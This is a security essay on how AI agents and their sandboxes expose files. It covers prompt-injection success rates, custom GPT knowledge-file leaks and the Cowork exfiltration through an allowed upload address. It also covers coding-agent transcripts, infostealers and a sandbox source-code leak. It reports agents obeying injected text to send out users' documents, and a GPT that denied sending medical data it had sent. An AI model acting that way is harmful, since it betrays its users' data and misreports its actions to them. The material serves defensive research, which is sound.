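*AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, included an early test of this kind. Against GPT-4o, an injection that named neither the user nor the model succeeded in 45.8% of cases, compared with 47.7% when it named both correctly. The rate fell to 23.2% with a wrong user name and 23.7% with a wrong model name. On these numbers, an attacker would have to be about 99% sure of the user's name before including it, and would usually do better to leave it out.

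Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, repeated the comparison on a simulated banking agent, with personal data as the target. The attack succeeded in 12.7% of cases when it used no names, 16.8% when both names were correct and 11.1% when it guessed wrong. Correct names raised the success rate more than in the earlier comparison and wrong guesses lowered it less, but the effects are still small.

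*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared two attackers with different knowledge of the target. One knew the user's exact task and details of the environment, such as file names, and prepared an injection for that case alone. The other prepared a single injection on a set of sample tasks, without knowing which task the user would give. Both used a language model to write injections, try them on the target and improve them. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the informed attacker succeeded in 44.6% of attempts and the uninformed one in 45.2%. Against GPT-5, the rates were 4.5% and 4.7%.

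Hofer and colleagues convincingly explain this by noting that the agent already has the file names, addresses and tool descriptions in its context, so the injection only has to redirect the agent, which can fill in the details itself. This suggests that not every fact about the environment makes an attack more likely to work. However, both attackers knew how the agent's tools and prompts were set up, so the experiment does not show how an attacker without that knowledge would do. The general injection also scored 0% against GPT-5 on travel tasks, which the attacker had not practised on.

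Their results also show that practice on the wrong system can be nearly useless. The researchers took injections that a second, more mechanical method had produced for Qwen3-4B, kept those that worked, and tried them on other models. These injections succeeded in roughly 22% to 36% of attempts on larger Qwen models, but in under 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attacker who rehearses on a copy of the victim's product therefore needs one that uses the same model, or at least a closely related one.

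A newer benchmark, *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026), gave agents long finance, consulting and legal tasks in shared workspaces of 115 to 328 files. The attacker was an insider or collaborator who could add files but often did not know which ones the agent would open. The more files there are, the less likely the agent is to come across a planted one. In some attacks, the attacker knew three or four keywords from the user's request, perhaps from office conversation, and used them to name the planted file to make the agent more likely to open it.

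Other attackers in Yang and colleagues' tests had no keywords but could run a background program that monitored which files the agent opened. The program then replaced a file the agent was likely to read again with a doctored version. These attackers didn't need to know the agent's task because they could monitor its work, but this required much more access than most outsiders have.

Attackers needed little knowledge of the task when the user had asked the agent to run the attacker's script. Attackers who knew the task and replaced a script made for it succeeded in 81% to 84% of cases, averaged over 12 models. Those who supplied a general-purpose script without knowing the task succeeded in 73%. The two attacks also differ in other ways, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much the knowledge helped. In both, the user had already directed the agent to the file, so there was little left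 to find.

Knowledge of the target can matter far more when the attacker has to discover a flaw in a program. *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (2026) compared AI attackers that had an inside view of their target with others that could only probe it from outside. The targets were web applications and compiled programs, not agents, and each result comes from 15 runs. Both groups succeeded every time on a web application with a path traversal flaw, which lets an outsider read files beyond the permitted folder. On a web application that failed to check digital signatures properly, the success rate was 100% with the inside view and 40% without it. On a compiled program with a password or key written into its code, the rates were 73% and zero.

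## From a visible path to an uploaded document

An attacker who knows where an uploaded document is stored still needs something to read the file and a way to get the contents out. Stealing the document usually takes five steps: the service stores the file at a path the attacker knows, a listing shows the file's name, the attacker judges from the name that the file is worth taking, a program reads it, and the contents reach the attacker. Attackers can sometimes manage without the listing or the name.

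### The life of an uploaded file

When a user attaches a spreadsheet to a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI saves it in the user's account, and a copy goes into /mnt/data in the container. Some of its text and figures also enter the conversation, where the model can use them.

These copies last for different lengths of time. According to OpenAI's *File Uploads FAQ*, a file stays in the user's account as long as the chat does. OpenAI deletes the file within 30 days after the user deletes the chat, unless it has to keep the file for security or legal reasons or has already removed the link to the user. Files that ChatGPT processes with its data-analysis tool follow a separate schedule that depends on the user's plan. An attacker with access to the container therefore has to act before it resets, but someone who takes over the user's account may be able to open the chat months later.

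OpenAI's *How do I delete files I upload?* says that content from a file added to a conversation is visible only to the user who uploaded it, and only in that thread. An attacker has to get around this restriction to reach another user's upload.

### What can stop the theft

Suppose a lawyer uploads a file named "Northgate-Ellery merger, board draft 4.docx" and asks an agent to check the definitions. An attacker may well know which folder the file goes into, but that is harmless if the folder is empty when the attacker reaches it. To make that more likely, the lawyer can delete the file when the agent is done, and the provider can give each chat a new container and destroy it soon afterwards.

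To list the folder, the attacker needs code or an agent running in the same environment as the file. Keeping the two in separate containers prevents this. Within one environment, Linux has separate permissions for listing a folder and opening the files in it. An administrator can let a program open files by name without letting it list the folder, which helps if the names are hard to guess. Other settings let a program see a file's name but not open the file.

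In that case the attacker gets only the file name, but that may be enough. The lawyer's file name reveals which two companies are discussing a merger and that a board is involved. Someone could trade shares on that information without reading the draft. A file called "biopsy positive, M Okafor.pdf" reveals a diagnosis. A neutral name avoids the problem. A service could also store uploads under random identifiers, but the agent often needs the original name to know which file the user means, so an attacker who controls the agent might still learn it.

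File permissions can keep a stranger's program from reading the draft, but they can't keep out the agent, which has to read it to do the job. If the agent follows a prompt injection, the attacker can use the agent's permissions. With those permissions, the agent can list the folder, judge the names and open the right file in one run, so the five steps don't give a defender five independent chances to stop the theft.

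The remaining obstacle is getting the contents out. This can stop an attacker who works through a planted document, but not one who is the user, because the service sends results directly to the user. People who built custom GPTs ran into this problem early on.

### Files supplied by the makers of custom GPTs

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that somebody has configured for a particular purpose, with written instructions and reference files known as "knowledge". OpenAI introduced custom GPTs in November 2023. When a custom GPT runs code, the maker's files go into /mnt/data, the same folder that holds the user's uploads. The user can ask about anything in that folder.

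In *Prompt Injecting Your Way To Shell*, Figueroa (2024) describes finding ChatGPT's container by accident. In May 2024 Figueroa, a researcher at 0DIN, was using ChatGPT to tidy up some Python code when it returned an error about a missing directory, which suggested that the code was running on a real file system. Using plain requests, Figueroa listed the top-level folders and found one that held OpenAI's internal files. Figueroa then uploaded a script, ran it, moved it to another folder and confirmed with a listing that it had arrived.

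None of this exposed a stranger's upload. The closest case was a file that Figueroa could open from a second account through a shared link. People may not realise that sharing a conversation also shares its files, but they still have to choose to share the conversation.

The makers' files differed because the person asking for them did not own them. 0DIN had built a GPT, and Figueroa got it to reveal its instructions and provide its knowledge files as a download. Figueroa was ready to claim a reward for this, but OpenAI's bug-bounty rules excluded code that runs inside the sandbox.

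OpenAI's conduct only partly fits Figueroa's conclusion that it allowed such downloads for the sake of transparency. The Decoder's *OpenAI's custom ChatGPTs might let users download your uploaded knowledge files* (2023) described the problem within days of the launch. OpenAI then added a notice warning makers that users could download uploaded files if Code Interpreter, the tool that runs code, was switched on. But it also added a check that let only the maker download the originals, so it evidently did not want users to have them.

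OpenAI checked permission at the download link, but code in the container could read a GPT's knowledge files freely, so an ordinary user could get around the check. In *When GPT Spills the Tea*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested 450 randomly chosen GPTs that had knowledge files. They downloaded original files from 284 of the 296 with Code Interpreter, 1,177 out of 1,266 files in all, and from none of the 154 without it. They reported the problem to OpenAI, which acknowledged the report.

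Using data on 651,022 GPTs from July 2024, Shen and colleagues estimated that the flaw put about 80,000 GPTs and 389,000 files at risk. They also reviewed 566 of the PDFs they had obtained and found explicit copyright notices in 163. The PDFs included books from major publishers, internal forms from a listed company and training material for an exam priced at more than $2,000.

Switching off Code Interpreter protected the original files, but their names and some of their text were still exposed. At the start of each conversation, OpenAI's server sent the names, types and sizes of the knowledge files to the user's browser, and anyone monitoring the traffic there could read them. A search tool then sent the full text of about 55% of the files in the GPTs tested. In these cases, a user could learn a file's name and read its contents without a container or path.

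This traffic was also more reliable than the GPTs' own answers. Shen and colleagues checked the file names that GPTs gave in conversation against the real ones. The answers were 84% accurate with Code Interpreter on and 65% with it off. Some GPTs left files out and others made them up.

Some makers had instructed their GPTs to keep the files secret, and six of the 296 GPTs with Code Interpreter refused the download for that reason. Shen and colleagues tested three such instructions in four settings: alone and with each of three sets of GPT instructions. The most explicit one blocked every download in three settings and let through a quarter of the files in the fourth. The other two each let everything through in three settings. A maker relying on such an instruction would have needed to test it on the finished GPT.

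The little evidence on whether users can still get these files in December 2026 suggests that some can. In a 2026 forum post, *Chat-only users can open/copy Custom GPT Knowledge files in the file panel*, a maker who had sold access to a GPT complained that its knowledge files now appeared in a side panel, where users could open and copy them. In *Is it expected that users can open Knowledge Base JSON files*, another maker could open a complete file in the iPhone app, but had tested this only from the account that created the GPT. Both reports are unconfirmed. A reply to the second maker advised treating everything a custom GPT can access as public, which seems sensible given how often the protections have failed.

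OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs. According to its *Troubleshooting GPTs*, the standard retirement date is December 11, 2026, and some workspaces have until February 2027. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* suggests plugins as replacements. Plugins can also include reference files, so makers will again have to decide what they can safely let users see.

### Several GPTs in one container

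When custom GPTs were new, users' own files were also at risk. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that OpenAI gave each user one container and ran all of that user's GPTs in it. He uploaded a file in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, then opened a GPT made by somebody else and had it list /mnt/data. The file was there, and the GPT could read or overwrite it.

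A user might have uploaded a spreadsheet of personal finances to ChatGPT and then opened a stranger's GPT to plan a holiday. The stranger's instructions could direct the GPT to look in the shared folder and open the spreadsheet. GPT makers were also at risk from each other. As soon as a private GPT ran code, its knowledge files went into the same folder, where the user's other GPTs could read them. A malicious GPT could also have changed the figures that another GPT was about to analyse.

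Two things limited the danger. The container reset after a period of inactivity, although users couldn't tell how long that was or force a reset. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, makers can't view users' conversations, so a malicious GPT's maker also needed a way to get the data out. A GPT can send data to an outside service, but ChatGPT may ask the user to approve the transfer. Rehberger showed that one GPT could reach another's files but did not report that anyone had stolen files this way.

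Rehberger told OpenAI about the problem in early November 2023, and OpenAI confirmed that it was a security flaw. When OpenAI had not fixed it after more than 90 days, Rehberger published the finding. OpenAI fixed the flaw in May 2024.

The fix left the path /mnt/data unchanged, but a stranger's GPT could no longer use it to reach the user's other files. Knowing the path is useful when two parties who don't trust each other share a container, because each can then reach the other's documents. An outsider without access to the container can do little with it.

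ChatGPT Work brings back a milder version of the problem, because one session can reach another session's folders. The folders all belong to the same user, but any session may include a document from a stranger. If the agent follows instructions in that document, it may be able to search the user's earlier work as well as the material for the current task.

### An unchecked attachment path in OpenClaw

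An outsider may also be able to reach a file through a program that fetches files automatically without checking which ones. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and talk to through messaging apps, including Apple's iMessage. An optional setting lets it copy iMessage attachments from a second computer into a local folder. Each attachment comes with a path that OpenClaw uses to find the file.

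OpenClaw accepted any path when it should have accepted only those inside the folders where iMessage keeps attachments, according to the project's advisory GHSA-x9cf-3w63-rpq9, listed in the GitHub Advisory Database as *OpenClaw vulnerable to sensitive file disclosure via stageSandboxMedia* (2026). An attacker who could change the path could make OpenClaw copy any file it had permission to read on the second computer.

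This attacker doesn't need a listing, only the path of something valuable, so files in default locations would be the most exposed.

The attack can work only if the owner has turned on iMessage attachments, OpenClaw is fetching them from another computer, and the attacker can tamper with the path information. The advisory doesn't explain how an outsider would do the tampering, so it is hard to tell how practical the attack was. Even if OpenClaw copies a file into its own folder, the attacker still needs a way to retrieve it.

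Because of these conditions, the project rated the flaw as medium. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.2.19* (2026), the official record of the flaw, gives it 7.5 out of 10 on one version of the standard severity scale and 8.2 on a newer version, both high. These scores don't account for how many installations have the risky settings, so they conflict with the project's rating less than they seem to. The flaw could only affect owners who used remote attachments, and they had good reason to take the higher scores seriously.

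The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation as of March 20, 2026. Version 2026.2.19 of OpenClaw fixed the flaw. The project also advised owners to turn off iMessage attachments if they didn't need remote ones, and to give OpenClaw as few permissions as possible on the second computer.

### A hidden way out of ChatGPT's container

OpenAI had blocked direct internet connections from ChatGPT's container, but Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes another way data could reach an outside server. Check Point sells security products, but OpenAI confirmed the underlying problem.

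The user's messages, text from uploaded files, and the model's output, such as a summary or a medical assessment, could all leave this way. The output might be worth more to an attacker than the document, since the model has already picked out what matters from a long contract or a set of accounts.

The attack began with malicious instructions in the conversation. An attacker could publish them as a productivity tip, or as a trick for unlocking paid features, and wait for people to paste them in. Once someone did, every new message in the chat could leak. The maker of a custom GPT could instead put the instructions into the GPT, so the victim only had to use it. Either way, the attacker could receive conversation data that OpenAI's rules did not allow outsiders to see.

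Check Point's researchers demonstrated the second method with a GPT that posed as a personal doctor. A test user uploaded a PDF of laboratory results that included the patient's name, described some symptoms and asked for an interpretation. The GPT gave one, while the researchers' server received the patient's identity and the medical assessment. ChatGPT never asked for approval to send anything, and when the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, it said no.

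According to Check Point, the model assumed the container couldn't send data out, so it didn't treat what was happening as a transfer that needed the user's consent. A defender therefore has to check the network, instead of asking the model, to find out whether data has left.

The user had already given the document to ChatGPT, which read it as part of the task, so the attacker only had to transfer it out and didn't need to know a path or get a file listing. The researchers also used the channel in the other direction, to run commands in the container and get the results back without anything appearing in the chat. With that access, an attacker could have explored the container's files directly, without going through the model's safety checks.

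OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem on its own, and it finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026. Check Point's account, published on March 30, describes only its own demonstrations and gives no sign that criminals had used the channel.

### Claude Cowork and a permitted destination

Closing hidden routes doesn't help if an attacker can use a permitted one. Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office work, as a research preview in January 2026. Users connect a folder on their computer, and Cowork reads and organises the files in it. Its code runs in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that can reach only a short list of internet addresses.

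Two days after the release, the AI security firm PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which demonstrates a theft that used one of those addresses. The test user connects a folder of confidential property documents, then uploads a file found online that is supposed to teach Claude how to analyse such documents but contains a hidden prompt injection. When the user asks for an analysis, Claude follows the hidden instructions and uploads a loan estimate from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The attacker can then ask Claude questions about the document, which contains financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers.

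Cowork did not ask the user to approve any of these steps. The attacker didn't know what was in the folder, but used the injection to tell Claude to take the largest file available, and so didn't need a path or file name. Giving the document a neutral name would not have protected it. However, an attacker who wanted a particular document would have had to describe it or get a listing first.

The upload went through because Anthropic's service was on the list of permitted addresses. Willison (2026) called this "a creative workaround". A list of permitted addresses controls which service receives the data but not whose account it goes to. Anthropic could prevent this theft by accepting uploads from a user's virtual machine only into that user's account. The same weakness can affect any permitted service where strangers can open accounts and receive files, including many code hosts and file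 storage services.

PromptArmor's main demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a different scenario, where the user uploaded a malicious guide while building an AI tool, the researchers also got Claude Opus 4.5 to send out customer records, although it was known to resist injections better. These are single demonstrations, so they show that the theft was possible but not how often it would succeed. Both models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how newer ones would respond to the same document.

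The weakness was older than Cowork. PromptArmor credits Rehberger with finding it in Claude's chat service, and says Anthropic acknowledged the report but didn't fix the problem. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates the discovery to October 2025, but places it in Claude Code. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that, after PromptArmor published its findings, Anthropic was deploying an update to the virtual machine to restrict its access to files. The update would reduce what an attacker could take, but it wouldn't by itself stop an upload to somebody else's account.

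Anthropic had also warned users about the risks of the preview and advised them not to give Cowork access to sensitive local files. A user who followed that advice would have kept the loan estimate out of the folder, and the attacker would have got something less valuable. But PromptArmor points out that Anthropic was also encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops, where many people keep sensitive files.

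## Caches, logs, configuration files and build leftovers

Agent software writes files that users didn't ask for and may not know about, such as session transcripts, copies of documents it has edited and saved logins. Other files come with the environment because the maker's build process (the automated steps that turn source code into a finished program) put them there. All of these files can contain the same secrets as documents a user uploads, such as a loan estimate, and some of them last much longer.

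### What Claude Code writes down

Claude Code saves transcripts in the developer's home folder. Anthropic's documentation warns that anything that passes through a tool ends up in the transcript, including file contents, command output and pasted text. For example, if the agent opens a project's .env file to find out why a program can't reach its database, and the file contains the database password, the transcript will contain a second copy of that password.

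The transcript is plain text, and only the operating system's file permissions protect it. These permissions normally keep out other users of the computer, but not a malicious tool running under the developer's account.

Removing a password from source code can create another copy of it. If a developer asks Claude Code to do this, the software first saves the original file so that the user can undo the edit. Changing the password is safer, because the old copies then stop working, though this may take a while if another program has cached the old password. OpenClaw had this kind of flaw until version 2026.4.23. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-45005*, it cached the secrets that outside services use to start its tasks, and kept accepting replaced ones until someone restarted it.

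The table shows the main files that Anthropic lists for Claude Code. Any program running under the user's account can normally read them.

| Files | What they may hold | How long they last |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Every message, tool call and result | 30 days by default; no limit for Claude Desktop and Cowork sessions unless the user or employer sets one |
| Large tool results | Output too long to keep in the transcript itself | 30 days by default |
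| File snapshots | Files as they were before Claude edited them | 30 days by default |
| Paste and image caches | Long pasted texts and attached pictures | 30 days by default |
| Scratchpad | Intermediate results, helper scripts and drafts | As long as the transcript, unless the operating system clears them sooner |
| Shell snapshots | The command-line environment that the agent's commands use | Until the session ends normally; a later clean-up removes any left by a crash |
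| Prompt history | Every prompt the user typed, with the time and project folder | Until the user deletes it |
| Heap snapshots | The program's memory, with the full conversation and any credentials in it | Until the user deletes them |
| Replaced plugin versions | The code of add-ons | 7 days after an update or removal |

Heap snapshots exist only if someone ran the command that creates them. They are easy to forget because Claude Code's command for clearing a project's data leaves them behind. Old plugins and other cached packages are usually less sensitive because most of their code is public, but an attacker can use their names and version numbers to work out which known flaws to try.

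Claude Code itself deletes transcripts after 30 days, so old ones probably stay on a computer whose owner has stopped using the program. It also pauses deletion when it can't determine how long to keep files, for example because a settings file is damaged. Users can shorten the period to one day or turn transcripts off, but some prefer to keep them. In October 2025 Willison, who had 379 MB of transcripts, called the deletion a "nasty default behavior" and explained how to postpone it for 274 years. He later recovered his lost prototype from such logs.

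Even a listing of these folders can reveal private information. On macOS and Linux, the scratchpad's path includes the project's path, with hyphens in place of slashes. A folder named -Users-dana-northgate-merger would reveal a user's name and a deal. Moonshot AI's coding agent, Kimi Code, instead names its prompt-history files with a code computed from the working folder's path. A stranger can't read the path from the code, but someone who guesses the path can check the guess by computing its code.

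### What an intruder can learn from the records

Gabi Beyo, a security researcher, spent 24 hours monitoring what Claude's command-line tool stored on Beyo's computer. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Assistant Creating a Perfect Blueprints for Attackers* reported the results in September 2025. The logs contained keys for OpenAI and Amazon's cloud, GitHub tokens, and database addresses that included passwords. They also revealed project codenames, the team's structure, the software it used and some of its security practices.

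To use such logs, an attacker must first be able to read files on the developer's computer, which is often the hard part. One day of one person's work also can't show what a typical log contains. Cyber Security News therefore went too far in concluding that these logs make patient reconnaissance obsolete and put sophisticated attacks within reach of beginners. The finding itself is unsurprising, since Anthropic describes the same behaviour in its documentation.

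The records can be useful to an intruder even if they contain no passwords. *Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026) describes a free tool that helps authorised testers find the files of Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity on a computer they have already entered. Kramer works at SpecterOps, which sells security testing. In its quietest mode, the tool checks a fixed list of locations and ranks session files by size and date without opening any. The tester then chooses a few to download.

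Kramer considers transcripts the most valuable files after saved logins, because they show what the user was working on and which internal systems were involved. Settings files can show which commands the agent may run without asking, which folders it trusts and which outside services it can reach. An intruder can use these settings to find out whether the agent has access that the intruder's own program lacks.

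This should make discovery easier, since one folder holds information that would otherwise be spread over many programs. But Kramer's published tests ran on Kramer's own computers and did not measure how much time the tool saves in an attack on a stranger.

### Configuration files and saved logins

Coding agents save logins so that users don't have to sign in every time. According to OpenAI's *Authentication*, Codex keeps them either in a plain text file called auth.json or in the operating system's credential store. OpenAI tells users to treat the file "like a password", but also suggests copying it to a machine without a browser to sign in there, so a thief who copies it could probably sign in too. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, the folder that holds auth.json can also hold settings, prompt history, logs and caches.

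A settings file can also store a secret by accident. When Claude Code asks to run a new command, the user can choose to always allow it. *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*, from bdtechtalks, describes how the software then saves the exact command in a settings file inside the project folder. If the command included a key, the file now contains it too, and the user may not realise this.

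This file sits in the project folder, so sharing the project can also share the file. Anthropic sets it up so that Git, the usual program for tracking and sharing code, ignores it, but this doesn't help if somebody copies the whole folder or overrides the setting. ironPeak's *Leaking secrets from the claud* (2026) reports that developers have pushed the configuration folders of several coding assistants to public GitHub repositories. Anybody can then read the files, and deleting them from the repository's current version leaves them in its history.

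OpenClaw stores more kinds of personal data than a coding agent, because people connect it to their messaging apps. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* advises owners to assume that anything in the OpenClaw folder may contain secrets or private data. The main configuration file, openclaw.json, may include access tokens, and transcripts can include private messages and tool output. If tools run in a sandbox, copies of the files they read or write can also accumulate in the folder.

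OpenClaw always removes recognised secrets from logs and transcripts, and owners can add patterns for it to match. Transcripts can still contain pasted secrets, presumably because no list of patterns covers every password. Owners can also replace a credential in a configuration file with a reference to a secret stored elsewhere, but this is optional for each credential, and "Plaintext still works". The agent can read any plaintext credential in a file it has permission to open.

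### Thefts by criminals

Criminals have already stolen files of this kind. In February 2026 Hudson Rock, which sells data about stolen credentials, described an infection by an infostealer, malware that copies valuable files from a victim's computer and sends them to its operator. The malware took the agent's memory files, the victim's openclaw.json and the private key that identified the victim's device to OpenClaw. The Hacker News (2026) reported that it also took soul.md, which contains the agent's operating principles and limits.

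The malware collected the .openclaw folder in a general sweep for certain file extensions and folder names. It had no feature specific to OpenClaw. An attacker could use the stolen access token to connect to the victim's agent from outside only if the owner had left the agent reachable from the internet. Hudson Rock also wrote that the thief had obtained "a mirror of the victim's life". It inferred this partly from soul.md, which contained instructions for the agent to be bold about reading and organising things. Hudson Rock said only that the memory files were likely to contain private messages and calendar entries.

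Hudson Rock expected criminals to start targeting agents' files deliberately, and by August some had. GitGuardian (2026) analysed a new version of Mini Shai-Hulud, malware that spreads through npm packages and steals developers' credentials. The campaign reportedly affected more than 800 packages. An earlier version, whose source code the criminals had published in May, searched 189 fixed locations for secrets. The August version searched 469, and the additions included files belonging to Cursor, OpenClaw, Codex and Gemini.

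Most of the growth was on Linux, where the list went from 89 locations to 290. If the malware had administrator rights there, it also tried to read every user's files, which file permissions can't prevent. Elastic, another security company, analysed the same malware and counted more than 300 search patterns, including some for Claude and Anthropic credentials. The two companies evidently counted different things, but they agree that the malware's makers now look for agents' credentials.

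The list of target locations shows that the criminals thought agent files worth adding, but not how many people lost those files or what the criminals did with them.

### OpenClaw's keys inside NVIDIA's sandbox

Putting an agent in a sandbox doesn't protect the credentials that go in with it. Pearl (2026), in *Thinking Outside The Box*, tested this on NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running OpenClaw more safely. NemoClaw runs the agent in a sandbox called OpenShell, which limits which files the agent can access and which internet addresses each program can contact. Pearl works at Lasso, a company that sells security for AI systems.

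In Pearl's first demonstration, a test user asked OpenClaw to build a cryptocurrency price tracker from a code repository that Pearl controlled. Installing the repository's software ran a hidden script. The script opened openclaw.json, which held OpenClaw's credentials and API keys (codes that identify a program to outside services) in plain text. It then sent the file's contents to Pearl through GitHub, which the default rules allowed. OpenClaw recognised the script as malicious only after it had sent the data.

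In a second demonstration, a malicious package kept running after it was installed. It repeatedly sent out the last 30 lines of the sandbox's command history, which can include anything the agent or user has typed. It also added an instruction to soul.md that changed how the agent would behave in later sessions. An intruder who can write to these files can therefore do lasting harm as well as read them.

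OpenShell's log records the sandbox's outgoing connections, so an attacker who reads it can work out which destinations the rules allow. Pearl points out that a script could consult the log to choose its next route out. A defender needs the log to investigate a theft, but it is safer to keep it where the agent can't read it.

Pearl reported the findings to NVIDIA, which replied that they fell outside its disclosure programme and that NemoClaw used OpenShell to limit the impact of such attacks. Pearl disagreed because the credentials had still leaked. NVIDIA's answer is reasonable for the computer outside the sandbox, which Pearl's scripts did not reach, but much weaker for the credentials, which a thief can use from anywhere. Limiting that damage requires keeping credentials out of the environment or restricting what they can be used for.

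Pearl tested an early alpha version and had to adjust it by hand, for instance by installing GitHub's command-line program and allowing another program to contact Discord, the chat service through which the second demonstration sent its data. According to Pearl, later versions had already fixed three of the four gaps that required these adjustments. The routes may have changed since April, but the same problem arises in any sandbox that lets an agent read a plaintext key and contact outside services.

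### Public Google keys that could open Gemini

Uploaded files and cached material can also be exposed on a provider's servers, without anyone entering the environment. For more than a decade, Google told developers that certain API keys were not secrets. A website that shows a Google map, for example, includes a key in its public code so Google knows which project to bill. Google used the same kind of key for its Gemini models, where a key works much like a password.

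*Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* (Leon, February 2026) explains how a published Google API key can come to give access to Gemini. A developer creates a key for a map and publishes it on a web page, as instructed. Years later, a colleague turns on Gemini for the same project. Unless somebody has restricted the old key, it now works for Gemini too, and Google did not warn the owner. A stranger can copy the key from the page, use it to request the project's uploaded files and cached content (material stored for the model to reuse), and run up the owner's bill.

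Leon works at Truffle Security, which makes a tool for finding leaked keys. The company searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 keys that Gemini accepted. Their owners included major financial institutions, security companies and Google. One of Google's keys had been on a product's public website since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

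To prove the point, the researchers used that key to request a list of available models, a test that Google had agreed was within its rules. They did not open anybody's documents. The figure of 2,863 is the number of keys that could authorise requests, not the number of projects with stored files. What a thief could take from a project depended on what its developers had uploaded or cached and not yet removed. The Stack's *Banks* describes how a thief might use the provider's own service to list the uploaded documents, then ask Gemini to describe their contents or look for secrets in them.

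Google first classified the behaviour as intended. After Truffle sent examples from Google's own websites, Google reclassified the problem in January 2026 as a privilege escalation, meaning that the keys had gained access they should not have had. Google began blocking the reported keys from Gemini and planned to make new keys from its AI Studio work only with Gemini by default. On February 2 it was still working on the underlying cause. Later that month it told The Stack that it had measures to detect and block attempts to use Gemini with leaked keys.

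CPO Magazine describes a follow-up by the security company Quokka, which found 35,000 exposed Google keys in a scan of about 250,000 apps. That figure includes exposed keys of any kind, so it can't be added to Truffle's count of keys that worked with Gemini.

### Source code inside the Gemini sandbox

The maker of an environment can also leave its own secrets inside it. In 2024, Google invited security researchers to Las Vegas to look for flaws in its AI products and gave them early access to a new version of Gemini. *We hacked Google’s A.I Gemini and leaked its source code* (Carta, 2025) describes what Roni Carta and Justin Gardner found there.

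Gemini could run Python code in a sandbox, and users could replace the code it had written with their own. Google offered up to $100,000 for escaping the sandbox, but Carta and Gardner instead looked for data inside it that should not have been there, as a member of Google's security team had suggested. They could not open a command line, so they used Python's ordinary file functions to list the contents of a system folder, with sizes and permissions. The listing included a 579 MB program.

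The researchers then had to copy the program out of Google's sandbox. Printing the whole file at once made the sandbox hang, and network restrictions blocked every attempt to connect to the internet. But the sandbox still showed users the output of their code, so the researchers printed the file in pieces of about 10 MB and reassembled it on their own computer.

Carta and Gardner could take the program apart with standard tools on their own machine. It contained folders of Python code from google3, Google's internal code repository. Some of the code handled requests from the sandbox to services such as Google Flights, Maps and YouTube. One file contained a string meant to detect attempts to copy the script, which made the discovery look like a serious leak.

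Google's security team had approved this code for public exposure well before the launch and had left the old safeguard in place. Carta's title, which mentions leaked source code, is therefore misleading about what went wrong.

The code still helped the researchers plan, because it showed how the sandbox sent requests to Google's other services. They noticed that a sandbox started by Gemini could use more of those services than one started by a user, and with prompt injection they occasionally reached what seemed to be the more privileged kind. They had also spotted a type of request that might have let them read files on Google's internal systems, but Google's team checked and found that the sandbox could not make it. Google treats code in the sandbox as untrusted and filters its requests outside the sandbox, so knowing how the requests worked did not get the researchers past the filter.

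Carta and Gardner found the real leak the next day in the same program. They searched its text for "Dogfood", Google's word for testing its own products internally before release, and found definitions from proto files, which specify how Google's systems structure the data they exchange. One set described the categories Google uses to classify user data. Others concerned credentials, permissions and identities. None contained users' data, but Google regards them as highly confidential, and they could help an attacker understand how its internal systems fit together.

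When Google builds a program, an automated step adds security definitions if it detects that the program may need them to enforce internal rules. The step added them to the sandbox program, which didn't need them, so they were published without anyone deciding to do so. Carta withheld the text for legal reasons, so outsiders can't judge how damaging it was. But Google's team examined the find with the researchers, and the event's organisers named the pair its most valuable hackers.

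One visible file held both code that Google was willing to show and definitions that it wanted to keep secret. Both were covered by a single name, size and set of permissions in the listing, and anyone who checked only the Python code would have thought the file was harmless. Destroying the container after each session would not have helped, because a new container would come with the same program. To catch the leak, Google would have had to inspect the finished program, including anything the build process had added to the code its reviewers had approved.

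## When a visible path is a vulnerability and when it is not

Most of what a listing shows in an agent's environment is harmless, such as the standard files of a Linux system, which anyone can download. Four questions pick out the cases that matter:

1. Is there anything of value behind the path?
2. Is it off limits to the viewer?
3. Can the viewer read or change it?
4. Can the result reach the attacker?

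An attacker can steal something only if the answer to all four questions is yes. Sabotage requires only the first three, because an attacker can delete or alter a file without getting anything back.

The viewer here is the person directing the search, who may be using a program that has more permissions than they do. An agent may be allowed to read its owner's keys, but the supplier who planted instructions for it in a spreadsheet is not. Security engineers call such an agent a "confused deputy" because it uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

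### Three cases

Suppose someone opens a new ChatGPT conversation, uploads nothing and asks ChatGPT to list the files in its container. The user can read most of the files and see the result in the chat, but the container holds nothing of value and OpenAI allows users to run code there. If OpenAI had left a password in the container, the same request would expose something valuable that users were not supposed to have.

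If a user can open another user's upload, the answer to all four questions is yes, because the service itself delivers the contents. The answers are also all yes when a file name reveals a secret, as soon as the viewer sees it in a listing.

If injected text makes an agent read its owner's keys, the keys can't leave an environment that has no outbound route. The attacker may still be able to do damage with them, for instance by having the agent use a database key to delete records in a database that the environment can reach.

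| Case | Anything of value? | Off limits to the viewer? | Can the viewer read or change it? | Can the result reach the attacker? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
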